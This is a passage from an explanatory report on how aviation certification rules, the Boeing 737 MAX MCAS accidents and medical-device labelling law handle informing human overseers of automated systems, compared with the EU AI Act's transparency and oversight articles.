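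Paragraph (a) requires the controls and information that pilots need for these tasks. Cessna feared that manufacturers would have to describe every function of every device in the flight manual, adding a lot of text of little use to pilots. The FAA answered that pilots must get all the necessary information, and that the task determines what is necessary. A pilot who has to level off at 10,000 feet needs to know her present altitude, the altitude she has selected and whether the autopilot is going to stop there, but not how the autopilot's software calculates the descent. Article 13 of the AI Act has no comparable test for choosing among sixty known limitations.

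Paragraph (b) requires the information to be clear, unambiguous and precise enough for the task. Pilots must be able to reach and use it in a way that fits the task's urgency, frequency and duration. A setting that pilots change once a month on the ground can be three menus deep, but the information they need to escape a sudden downdraught must be quicker to reach. Where safety requires it, the equipment must also make pilots aware of the effects of their own actions. For example, a pilot who selects a new altitude should be able to see that the autopilot has accepted it.

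That last requirement does not cover what the automation does on its own. Paragraph (c) partly fills this gap by requiring the equipment's "operationally-relevant behavior" to be "predictable and unambiguous" and to let pilots intervene in a way that suits the task. Suppose an autopilot descends gently or steeply depending on a mode selected twenty minutes earlier, and the display looks the same in both modes. Even if the manual described both modes accurately, the equipment would still be ambiguous to a pilot deciding whether to intervene. The manufacturer would have to show the mode on the display or remove the difference between the modes.

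Predictable behaviour can still be wrong. A speed display that always stopped updating in heavy ice would be predictable to anyone who knew about the fault, so other rules would have to prohibit it.

Paragraph (d) turns the usual arrangement around by requiring equipment to help people manage their own mistakes. If a pilot types in the wrong destination, for example, the navigation display might draw the new route before she confirms it, so that she sees it leading the wrong way. The duty applies "to the extent practicable" and only to errors that designers can reasonably expect in service. It excludes:

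- errors of skill in flying by hand, such as a misjudged landing;
- errors that result from malicious intent;
- errors that result from recklessness showing a substantial disregard for safety;
- errors that result from violence or threats, including what a pilot does under duress.

Automation bias is not on this list. A pilot who has stopped checking an autopilot after hundreds of uneventful flights is rarely malicious or reckless, and designers can expect her behaviour because psychologists have described it for decades. The paragraph therefore arguably requires manufacturers to account for such inattention in their designs as far as is practicable, which would go further than the AI Act's duty to enable awareness of the bias.

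### One failure, from sensor to checklist

Section 25.1302 works alongside more specific rules. Section 25.1309 limits how often dangerous failures may occur and requires the aeroplane to inform pilots of unsafe conditions. Section 25.1322 covers alerts. Sections 25.1581 to 25.1587 require a flight manual with operating limits, procedures and performance data.

Suppose the right engine of an airliner overheats during the climb.

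| What happens | Rules that mainly apply |
|---|---|
| A sensor detects the heat | 25.1309(b), on the probability of failures |
| The aeroplane informs the pilots in time for them to act | 25.1309(c) |
| A light and a sound get their attention, and a message identifies the right engine | 25.1322 |
| The pilots carry out the procedure for an overheating engine | Flight manual rules, and training requirements outside part 25 |
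| They reduce power on the right engine and see that the correct engine has responded | 25.1302 |
| The engine cools and the alert disappears | 25.1322 |

The form of the alert depends on how quickly the pilots must react. Under the European version of the alerting rule, published by EASA, a red warning requires pilots to notice and respond immediately. An amber or yellow caution requires them to notice immediately but lets them respond later, and an advisory is less urgent still. Warnings and cautions must reach at least two senses, usually sight and hearing.

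An alert must help pilots identify the problem and work out what to do, but it doesn't have to include the remedy. According to EASA's guidance, corrective actions normally come from checklists, training or basic airmanship. The overheat message is useful because the pilots already know which procedure goes with it. When pilots have no time for a checklist, for example because the aeroplane is about to hit the ground, EASA recommends a dedicated voice or tone and a visual alert in each pilot's main field of view.

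The rule also requires designers to minimise false and nuisance alerts. EASA warns that frequent false alerts increase pilots' workload and reduce their confidence in the alerts, so they may ignore a real one. EASA also advises against alerts for conditions the crew doesn't need to be aware of. This gives aviation manufacturers a reason to avoid excessive warnings, which Article 14 of the AI Act does not clearly give providers.

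The FAA's draft amendment to section 25.1309(c) stated that "the applicant" must provide information about unsafe conditions. Canada's aviation authority objected that a manufacturer might read this as a call for documents or training, when the purpose was to alert pilots. The FAA (2024) agreed and changed the text to require that "the airplane and systems" provide the information. At the request of Boeing and the Canadian and Brazilian authorities, it also added that pilots must be able to take corrective action "in a timely manner". In terms of the five steps, the final text requires information that the overseer can use when she has to decide, while the draft could have been met by only delivering the information to her.

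The same amendment extended this approach to flight controls. Computers in many modern airliners can switch to a different control mode after a fault, and the aeroplane then responds differently to the same movement of the stick. The revised section 25.671 requires the aeroplane to alert the pilots whenever such a switch significantly changes or degrades normal handling, and to indicate when its main controls are close to the limit of what they can do. Without these signals, a pilot might learn of either condition only when the aeroplane failed to respond as expected.

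### Failures that set off no alert

An alert depends on a sensor detecting the problem. If an engine temperature sensor fails and shows a normal reading, the engine appears healthy to the pilots even if it isn't. Under EASA's guidance, the failure of a system's only sensor should therefore produce an alert, while the loss of one sensor among several may not need one. Applicants must also consider whether a single fault could disable both a system and the alert meant to report its failure.

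A latent failure is a fault that nobody detects when it occurs. Section 25.1309(b) requires manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical, and otherwise to minimise how long they stay hidden. Neither requirement applies if the system would meet the limits on dangerous failures even with the hidden fault already present.

The FAA set a numerical limit on hidden failures for the most dangerous combinations of failures. Suppose a fire would destroy the aeroplane only if the fire detector had already failed unnoticed, and a further backup is impractical. Among other conditions, the probability that the detector has failed may not exceed 1 in 1,000. If detectors fail silently once in 100,000 flight hours on average, and mechanics test them every 1,000 hours, the probability just before a test is about 1 in 100, ten times the limit. Testing every 100 hours would reduce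 it to 1 in 1,000. Such a test can become a compulsory part of the aeroplane's maintenance, so that a mechanic finds the fault the pilot could not see.

Unlike the aviation rules, Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act do not limit how long a failure may go unnoticed. However, the aviation calculation works only for faults that engineers have anticipated and can assign a rate to. It offers less protection when a system does exactly what its software specifies in a situation nobody considered.

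### What is left for the manual

In its reply to Cessna, the FAA said a major function of section 25.1302 is to require that "installed systems, rather than the AFM, provide information ...". The AFM, or airplane flight manual, still matters for general limitations, such as the highest speed at which pilots may extend the flaps, and for procedures they can learn in advance. But it can't be used to monitor current conditions, such as whether the right engine is overheating.

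This arrangement leaves the overseer much better informed than a manual alone would, but it depends on several choices that the pilot does not make. The information must be necessary for "defined tasks", and the applicant's own analysis largely determines what those tasks are. If the manufacturer treats a function as automatic and assigns pilots no task related to it, paragraph (a) may require no information about it. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents showed how serious the consequences of that judgement can be.

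Approval can also depend on assumptions about training. Under the FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), a guidance circular with the same title as the rule, applicants may assume that a qualified crew has been trained and checked on the equipment. Cessna objected that manufacturers nearly always seek design approval before a training programme has been accepted, so they would have to guess what the training will require. The FAA replied that they need only document novel, complex or highly integrated features, and new assumptions that could affect training time or procedures. The FAA may therefore approve a display because it is clear to pilots with particular training, before anyone has designed that training. If an airline later shortens the course, its pilots will understand less of the display.

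Older designs can also be exempt from the rule. The FAA explained that section 25.1302 doesn't apply to minor changes to a flight deck. Even after a significant change, the manufacturer need not apply newer rules to parts that the change does not affect, or where compliance would be impractical or add little to safety. The AI Act has a similar exception for systems already on the market. In both cases, an overseer may unknowingly be working with equipment that its maker could not sell as a new design.

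Section 25.1302 also does not cover everything pilots read in flight. Many pilots carry charts and manuals on portable tablets, which are not part of the aeroplane's design, so the section does not apply when a tablet disagrees with the installed navigation display. When two installed displays disagree, the FAA tells the applicant in its guidance to describe what the crew should conclude and do. The FAA accepts a procedure for ignoring the wrong display, provided the pilots are fully aware of the conflict and understand it.

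### Can a learning system be predictable?

Engineers normally gain confidence in flight software by tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a study of aviation certification and AI governance, explains that this fails for neural networks because their behaviour comes from their training and numerical weights, neither of which appears in the requirements. A network with fixed weights can be fully repeatable, so the study goes too far when it also argues that networks fail the assumption that the same input always gives the same output. The difficulty is that nobody can tell from the requirements how a network will respond to an untested input.

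Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists landing aids that use a camera to recognise the runway among the uses of AI in aviation. Suppose such a system identifies the runway correctly on 9,999 of 10,000 test approaches but mistakes a wet taxiway for it on the other one. The pilot can predict that the system will almost always be right, but not that it will fail on that approach if it looks like the others from her seat.

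Section 25.1302 demands "predictable and unambiguous" behaviour, but its text does not settle whether "predictable" means that the system is reliable or that pilots can foresee when it will go wrong. The camera system probably meets the demand in the first sense, but it does not in the second. Ordinary equipment also fails without warning, but an engineer can often add a sensor that detects the fault. When the camera system reaches a wrong answer, there is no broken part for a sensor to detect, because the system has processed the image as it always does.

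In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) accepts that requirements may not fully describe how a learning system behaves, and that changes in operating conditions or data quality can affect it. It adds that people may trust such a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### How the AI Act reaches the flight deck

The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to aircraft systems only indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take account of the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. These include Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 26, so aviation's own licensing and training rules still govern pilots' competence as overseers. The terms of reference for EASA's AI project list the aircrew regulation among those it intends to amend.

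EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. An NPA, or notice of proposed amendment, is a draft open to public comment. EASA describes this one as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to Chapter III, Section 2. The specifications are general standards for AI that assists people or cooperates with them. A second proposal is to link these standards to the rules that govern particular activities. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (AIN, 2025) reported that EASA planned to publish the second proposal in 2026. As of September 2026, EASA had neither published it nor responded to the comments on NPA 2025-07, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

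Manufacturers have some guidance in the meantime. In its 2023 AI roadmap, EASA wrote that certification projects were already using its first two concept papers on AI through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design that existing rules do not adequately cover. CS 25.1302 also makes no exception for AI, so its requirement that systems behave predictably for the pilot applies to a neural network on the flight deck as it does to a conventional autopilot.

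### Explaining the system while someone is using it

According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026), EASA divides explainability by audience. Developers need explanations to build and test a system, and organisations need them afterwards for maintenance and governance. Operational explainability covers what end users, such as pilots or controllers, learn from the system while using it.

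NPA 2025-07 treats making a system's limitations knowable to its overseers as a safety matter. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that explainability in operation and human-centred design are key to ensuring that operators "understand the system's limitations and can safely intervene when necessary". According to EASA's paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities, users need information about the system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, at a level of detail that fits the situation.

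An explanation of how the system reached an answer may not let a pilot judge whether to rely on that answer. The camera system could outline the runway it has found on the image, so that a pilot with a clear view through the window can check for an error directly by comparing the two. It could also report that the light is lower than in any of its tests. She would then know that a general limitation applies now, though the answer may still be right.

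That second kind of message is possible only if the manufacturer has established where the system works. Under the proposal, organisations have to define an operational domain, the conditions in which the system will operate, and ensure that training and test data represent it accurately. Comparing current conditions with this domain could give the pilot a useful live warning, but it would not help with the wet taxiway if the domain included wet runways in normal light.

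The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warned Halldale that an AI system at the edge of its intended domain may stop giving answers, or make one up without telling the user. EASA replied to Halldale that its proposal addresses uncertain results and data from outside that domain. The association also wants to exclude "black box" systems, whose inputs and decisions people can't understand or trace. This is a demanding standard for pilots, who fly safely today without following a flight computer's internal calculations. It makes more sense for investigators, who have to reconstruct why a system failed, and the association does mention access after a failure.

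Some developers already promise explanations to crews. Ryan describes FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit tool that helps pilots organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Its maker, Kairós, intends the reasoning to be traceable and leaves the decision to the pilot. Section 25.1302 is a sensible test of such a claim because it requires information to suit the urgency of the task. Reasoning that takes a minute to read might help a crew choose an alternative airport, but it would be useless to a pilot with five seconds to abandon a landing.

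EASA told Halldale that it has also proposed initially limiting how safety-critical an AI system may be and barring certified systems from learning during operation. Developers would have to train them offline and introduce updates through a controlled process. This would help keep pilots' knowledge of a system accurate, since its behaviour couldn't drift between flights. An update could still make that knowledge out of date if nobody told pilots what had changed.

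The explanations a user needs depend on what she can still do. In EASA's classification, Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The proposal extends EASA's guidance to Level 3 and to techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) acknowledged that the user in Level 3 operations might be at a remote location "or not present during the operation".

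A remote overseer can see only what the aircraft transmits, so her screen has to replace both the instruments and the view through the window. At the highest level, 3B, people can't override the system's decisions, so someone on the ground who knew the system was failing couldn't correct it. Safety would have to come from the design and from monitoring across many flights. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, or a 3B system before 2050, though the technology may well be ready before the rules are.

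## What did the Boeing 737 MAX accidents show about telling pilots?

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed soon after takeoff, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor caused an automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down repeatedly.

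Before the first crash, the pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. By the second crash, the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual describing the symptoms of the failure and the steps pilots should take. The day before the first crash, the same fault had occurred on the same Lion Air aeroplane, but a different crew landed it safely. Comparing the three crews gives some idea of how much a warning can help an overseer.

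### How MCAS worked

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, Boeing found during design that the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report on the Lion Air crash by the Indonesian investigation agency, KNKT, Boeing added MCAS to meet a rule against the controls becoming lighter as the aeroplane approaches a stall, and to make the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training to switch.

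MCAS worked in four steps:

1. A vane outside the aeroplane measured the angle of attack. The MAX has two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.
2. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the reading exceeded a threshold, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to lower the nose.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse this movement with the electric trim switches on their control wheels.
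4. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS lowered the nose again.

In a real approach to a stall, the angle-of-attack reading would soon fall and MCAS would return the stabiliser to its original position. When the sensor stuck at a high value, MCAS could keep pushing the nose down repeatedly. Pilots could stop it by using two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, and then turn the trim wheel by hand. Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts electric nose-down trim too, but Boeing designed the MAX so that this did not work while MCAS was operating.

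The false reading had other effects, most of them before MCAS activated. As the aeroplane left the ground, the captain's control column began to shake loudly, which warns of a stall. Messages then appeared because the captain's speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. The nose dropped and the column grew heavy only after the pilots raised the flaps. The trim wheel spins audibly when the stabiliser moves, but KNKT thinks the noise of the shaking column may have drowned it out. The movement also did not resemble the fault that pilots had trained for, a "runaway stabiliser" that moves continuously, because MCAS moved the stabiliser for a few seconds and then paused after the pilots corrected it.

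### How MCAS came to be left out of the manuals

In March 2016, Boeing proposed removing MCAS from the crew operations manual and from the list of differences between the MAX and older 737s. It argued to the FAA that MCAS ran automatically in the background, that crews would not encounter it in normal operation, and that existing procedures already covered any failure. The FAA agreed, though nobody recorded the reasoning in the minutes. In these discussions, Boeing and the FAA did not consider the failure that later occurred.

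Boeing's case had some support in the regulations. Section 25.1585(b) keeps information out of the flight manual if it is not directly related to airworthiness or not under the crew's control. This rule makes sense if the flight deck itself gives pilots the information they need, which is how the FAA describes the roles of the manual and the equipment. Pilots had neither a description of MCAS in the manual nor an indication of it on the display.

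Boeing also decided in March 2016 to extend MCAS to lower speeds, according to the NTSB. This raised the maximum stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, out of a possible 4.2. Two uncorrected activations were now enough to reach the nose-down limit, instead of seven. KNKT found that Boeing briefed the FAA's flight-test staff on the change but did not update the stabiliser's safety assessment. The FAA's flight-control specialists may therefore not have known about the change.

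### What the safety assessment assumed about pilots

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", the second-lowest of four severity grades. If Boeing had classified it one grade higher, as "hazardous", it would have had to trace the possible causes in detail and would probably have needed a second sensor. Boeing chose the lower grade because it expected pilots to recognise the movement readily, respond within three seconds, trim away the extra force on the column and, if necessary, carry out the runaway-stabiliser procedure from memory. It took these assumptions from FAA guidance and used them for all its models.

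Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor, so the pilots felt the nose drop without the shaking control column or the conflicting speed and altitude readings. According to KNKT, the tests covered stabiliser movements of up to 0.6 degrees but not 2.5. The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after Boeing changed the design, which is hard to reconcile with KNKT's account. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would correct each in turn.

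The three-second figure was about right for a pilot's first reaction but far too short for a pilot to diagnose the problem. On flight 610, the captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of MCAS's first activation, but MCAS ran for ten seconds before he used the electric trim. The crew of the previous day's flight also reacted within two or three seconds, then took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to work out what was wrong.

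KNKT estimated how often the single sensor would fail. By the time of the Lion Air crash, the MAX fleet had flown roughly 500,000 hours with two sensors on each aircraft, and one sensor had failed. That is one failure per million sensor-hours, which is acceptable for a "major" failure (up to one in 100,000) but ten times the limit for a "hazardous" one (one in 10 million). A rate based on one failure is not very reliable. Over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, the whole 737 fleet had 25 stick-shaker activations around takeoff, mostly due to these sensors, or about one per 10 million hours. That rate is close to the hazardous limit. Boeing never had to make the comparison, because it had assumed that pilots would cope.

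### The alert that did not appear

The aeroplane's systems already had data showing that its angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. On flight 610, the flight recorder logged a difference of about 21 degrees between their readings, starting before takeoff. Boeing's approved design for every MAX included an AOA DISAGREE message to alert pilots to such a disagreement. A subcontractor wrote the display software so that the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. Neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed this before the MAX entered service. When Boeing found out soon afterwards, it concluded that the missing message did not endanger flights and left the correction for the next software update.

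An alert that silently fails can mislead pilots more than having no alert. Pilots who had flown older 737s would expect the alert if the sensors disagreed, so its absence could suggest that the sensors were fine. The missing alert also misled the mechanics. KNKT believes the crew who landed safely would most likely have logged the alert had it appeared. Its repair instructions include checking the sensors' values, unlike those for the speed and altitude messages that the crew did log. A working alert might therefore have led to a repair before flight 610 took off.

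### Three crews and one failure

| | Lion Air 043, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sensors | About 21° | About 21° | About 59° |
| Relevant information available | An engineer told the captain about the replaced sensor | Log entry on the speed and altitude messages | FAA directive and Boeing bulletin |
| Automatic nose-down movements before the crew used the cutout switches | 12 | More than 20, and the crew never used them | 2 |
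| Outcome | Landed | Crashed | Crashed |

Before Lion Air flight 043 left Denpasar, an engineer told the captain that he had replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor and fixed the problem. The new sensor was misaligned. When the control column began to shake, the captain gave control to the first officer, compared the displays and found that his own were wrong. KNKT thinks that knowing about the sensor helped him. He also had help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, who noticed that the aeroplane was diving. After 12 activations, the captain decided that the stabiliser was moving by itself and used the cutout switches. A few minutes later he turned the electric trim back on, but the nose-down movement resumed almost at once, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight.

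He did all this without knowing that MCAS existed, and afterwards he could not explain what had happened. In the maintenance log he entered the speed and altitude messages and a warning light, but not the shaking control column, the moving stabiliser or the cutout switches. In a separate safety report he blamed the speed trim system, an older function. KNKT attributes the gaps in the log to his incomplete understanding of how the symptoms were connected. The engineer in Jakarta addressed the speed and altitude fault. On flight 610, the cockpit recorder captured no crew discussion of the previous flight's problems.

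That crew faced the same symptoms the next morning. The captain asked for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, but the first officer did not begin reading the checklist until more than three and a half minutes later. The checklist could hardly have helped, because one step requires pilots to compare speeds while the aeroplane is stable and in trim, which MCAS prevented. The two speed displays also differed by only about 15 knots, and the checklist treats a reading as unreliable at 20. Meanwhile the captain kept countering MCAS with the electric trim but did not tell the first officer, even when he handed over control. The first officer trimmed too briefly, and within about a minute the aeroplane was in a steep dive. He could not pull it out even with more than 100 pounds of force on the column.

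The pilots of flight 302 had access to better information. On 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive that revised the MAX flight manual. According to the NTSB, the new text described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading, including repeated nose-down trim and increasing force on the control column. It required pilots to perform the runaway-stabiliser procedure and leave the switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. Boeing issued a bulletin for the crew operations manual with the same emphasis and sent messages to airlines.

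These documents show what the manual contained, but not what the two pilots had read or remembered. The pilots seem to have known the main step, since they discussed the cutout switches after the second activation and the recorded data indicate that they used them. But ordinary 737 training already included the procedure, so they may have known it without the directive.

The switches stop the stabiliser from moving but leave it where it is. The captain had only partly corrected the first activation, so the aeroplane remained out of trim and the crew had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder logged two brief nose-up trim inputs, so the electric trim was probably on again, contrary to the directive. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again. The captain of flight 043 had also turned the trim back on, but he was able to turn it off again.

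The bulletin may even have encouraged the crew to try the autopilot. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the bulletin's wording indicated that the failure would occur only in manual flight, and the training manual recommended using automatic flight to reduce workload in abnormal situations. The captain tried twice to engage the autopilot at about 400 feet, with the column still shaking, and failed both times.

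### The dispute over the last crew

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published its final report, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), in December 2022. According to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24, the report's finding on probable cause dealt only with the activation of MCAS. Africanews' *State investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737-8 Max crash* (2022) reported that Amdeye Ayalew, who led the investigation, blamed Boeing for failing to disclose the problems with MCAS "early and attentively".

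The US and French accident investigation agencies both published separate comments, which is unusual. The NTSB (2022) did so because the Ethiopian bureau had left the US comments out of the final report. A month later the NTSB (2023) published further objections and repeated that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. Neither side was a complete outsider, since the NTSB represented the country that built the aeroplane and the Ethiopian bureau belongs to the transport ministry of the airline's home country.

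The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because MCAS can have started the dive even if a different response would have saved the aeroplane. In 2019 the NTSB itself concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not account for how several simultaneous alerts affect pilots. But investigators who consider only MCAS learn little about why a crew that used the right switches could not recover, which anyone writing the next warning would need to know.

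### What three flights can and cannot show

The crew of Flight 043 recovered without having heard of MCAS, while the pilots of Flight 302 took the central step of the published procedure and still crashed. These outcomes don't show how much the information could help. KNKT believes that knowing about MCAS would have improved the Lion Air pilots' chances. This is plausible because they lacked time, and a crew that recognises a fault need not spend nearly four minutes working it out.

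Three flights are too few to test that belief. Suppose half of all uninformed crews would crash after this failure, and a warning reduced the share to one in five. One informed crew in five would still crash, and flight 302's crew could have been among them. The flights also differed in other ways, such as the size of the sensor error and the presence of a third pilot on flight 043. Investigators studied flight 302 because it crashed. If an informed crew had handled the fault well, the only record might have been a few lines in a maintenance log, as it was after flight 043.

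The flights suggest that it helps pilots to have specific information about their own aeroplane. The captain of flight 043 knew that a mechanic had just replaced the left sensor, which was closer to the failure he faced than anything in a manual. The directive described a general limitation, and the crew of flight 302 still had to recognise it through the noise and correct the trim before they cut off the motor.

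The later redesign made safety depend less on pilots recognising the failure. Boeing announced that MCAS would operate only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never move the stabiliser further than pilots could overcome with the column. The FAA (2022) listed seven safety issues in its review of the aeroplane, including three about the design of MCAS and others about the crew's recognition of the failure and the missing AOA DISAGREE message.

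### What manufacturers must now disclose

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Its disclosure rules are now in section 44704(e) of the United States Code's *Title 49—Transportation*. For large aeroplanes, the FAA must require manufacturers to submit:

- the design, intended functions and failure modes of any system that, without a command from the crew, operates a safety-critical control function or otherwise changes the flight path or airspeed;
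- similar details for autopilots and automatic throttles;
- any failure that the manufacturer expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results;
- any handling quality that would break the rules without added software;
- safety assessments of these automatic systems and of other components whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

MCAS would have fallen under the first item whatever its severity grade, so a manufacturer can't avoid disclosure by classifying a failure as merely "major". Manufacturers must also report changes that would materially alter their submissions, which would cover the increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

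The FAA must then ensure that the manuals describe how such a system operates and what pilots should do if it fails or behaves abnormally. A manufacturer that knowingly violates these provisions faces a civil penalty of up to $1,000,000 for each violation, and the FAA must consider how long the manufacturer withheld what it knew. The drafting is odd because the duty concerning manuals falls on the FAA, yet the penalty clause covers manufacturers that violate it. The clause presumably applies to a company that knowingly keeps a required description out of the manuals.

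Of the five steps, the statute mainly secures the first two. It requires the safety assessment, and it requires the information to reach the regulator and the manual. It does not require the description to be understandable, pilots to understand it, or the flight deck to help them use it in time. The ban on leaving such systems out of the manual would have given the Lion Air crews a description of MCAS. But the flight manual that applied to flight 302 already contained much of what the statute now requires, including a procedure for the failure.

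How well the statute works also depends on what the manufacturer has found out. Boeing could have disclosed its entire assessment and still passed on the mistaken belief that pilots would respond in three seconds.

### Testing pilots' responses instead of assuming them

In September 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers reconsider every safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, taking into account all the alerts that pilots might face together. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for validating such assumptions and write those methods into its rules, and to set standards for displays that show pilots the most urgent action first. The NTSB cites a 2002 study by the FAA and industry that had already found the existing methods for assessing human error unsatisfactory.

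A joint technical review by several aviation authorities published recommendations on the MAX in October 2019. A working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association examined that review and eleven other documents in *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023). The group sorted the human-factors recommendations into themes that included assumptions about crews, response times and the choice of representative pilots.

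In May 2023, more than three years after the NTSB's request, GAMA found that there was still no guidance on validating assumptions about how pilots will respond in a hazard assessment. It proposed that industry create a method, although the NTSB had wanted the FAA to do so. The FAA had published draft guidance on safety assessments in December 2022, and Congress had ordered an expert review of pilot-response assumptions, including cases with conflicting alerts. The FAA's 2024 amendment to section 25.1309 covers informing pilots in time to act, but it does not provide a way to test whether pilots will act in time.

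CATA's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flight crew* describes how the US, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities have agreed to run tests of this kind under section 25.1302. They took up the subject in April 2018, before either crash. Under the agreed method, manufacturers should put at least three to five crews, with a range of experience, through realistic scenarios without telling them which failures to expect. Trained observers should record hesitation and misunderstanding as well as errors, and then interview the pilots. Testing MCAS this way, with a simulated sensor failure, would have exposed crews to the shaking control column and the conflicting displays, but it might still have missed the problem. If one crew in five would respond wrongly, a test with five crews would produce no wrong responses about a third of the time, and a test with three crews about half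 the time.

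## What do medical-device rules require?

Medical-device law relies more on written information than aviation law does. The FAA expects pilots to get most of what they need from the flight deck itself. In the United States, a device without adequate directions for use is "misbranded", and its maker may not sell it. But US and EU device rules also rank a warning below a safer design. US law also has an unusual exception for some software that advises clinicians, which is exempt from device regulation if it lets them check the reasons for its advice.

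### Directions for laypeople and for professionals

Section 801.5 of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) medical-device rules defines adequate directions for use as those a layperson can follow to use a device safely and for its intended purposes (eCFR, *Medical devices; adequate directions for use*). Directions may be inadequate if they omit a use that the maker advertises, or the dose, frequency, duration, timing, method or preparation. These examples suit a device such as a home nebuliser, and none of them concerns how often a device gives a wrong answer. However, the list is open-ended, and nobody can use a diagnostic program safely without some idea of how often it is wrong.

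Many devices are too risky for a layperson to use, however good the directions. *Prescription devices* (2024), section 801.109 of the Code of Federal Regulations, therefore exempts a device from the layperson standard if it is safe only under the supervision of a licensed practitioner. The maker may sell the device only to practitioners or on their orders, and must give them the information they need to use it safely, including relevant hazards, side effects, precautions and contraindications (reasons not to use it on a particular patient).

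The maker may leave this information out of the package if practitioners commonly know it already. This exemption makes sense for a scalpel but should rarely apply to an AI tool, because a weakness such as trouble with blurred scans is specific to one product and isn't taught in medical school. A radiologist's general knowledge could even mislead her if she expects the tool to miss the same bleeds that a tired colleague would.

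The prescription rule treats a licence as evidence of knowledge. A radiologist's licence shows that she can read scans, but not that she can interpret a table of error rates. Courts rely on doctors' knowledge in a similar way under the learned-intermediary doctrine, which says that a manufacturer generally doesn't have to warn the patient if it adequately warns the doctor.

### What EU instructions must contain

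The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, sets out the contents of the instructions for use in Annex I. Among other things, they must state:

- the intended purpose, patient groups and users;
- the device's performance and, where users need it, its degree of accuracy;
- contraindications, side effects and residual risks (those that remain after the maker has applied its safety measures);
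- any special training or qualifications that users need;
- warnings, limitations of use, and what to do if the device malfunctions or its performance changes in a way that may affect safety.

The device regulation requires instructions to be written in terms "readily understood by the intended user". Article 13 of the AI Act requires only that instructions be clear to the deployer, so the device regulation more directly addresses the needs of the radiologist who has to catch the system's mistakes.

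The clause on malfunctions deals with what a user should do once something has gone wrong, which is useful only if she notices the problem. She will notice if an X-ray machine produces no image. But when a program misses a bleed on a scan, its screen looks the same as it does for a healthy patient, so she wouldn't know to follow an instruction to stop using it after a malfunction.

### Why a warning is the last resort

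Before it writes a warning, a manufacturer has to consider whether it can remove the danger. The EU regulation and ISO 14971, the international standard on managing device risks, give the same order of priority. Suppose nurses sometimes type 50 instead of 5.0 into an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate. The manufacturer should consider:

1. Safe design, such as a motor that can't run faster than the highest safe rate.
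2. Protective measures, such as an alarm that sounds when the rate is unusually high.
3. Information for safety and, where appropriate, training, such as a warning in the manual to check the decimal point.

The motor protects every patient, whoever is on duty, but the warning protects a patient only if several steps succeed. If, for example, it reaches 90 per cent of nurses, 80 per cent of those read it, 70 per cent of those still remember it months later, and 80 per cent of those act on it during a busy shift, the warning works for only about 40 per cent of nurses. Manufacturers can check some of this in human factors validation tests, in which representative users perform critical tasks with the finished product, but a test can't easily reproduce the months between reading a manual and needing it.

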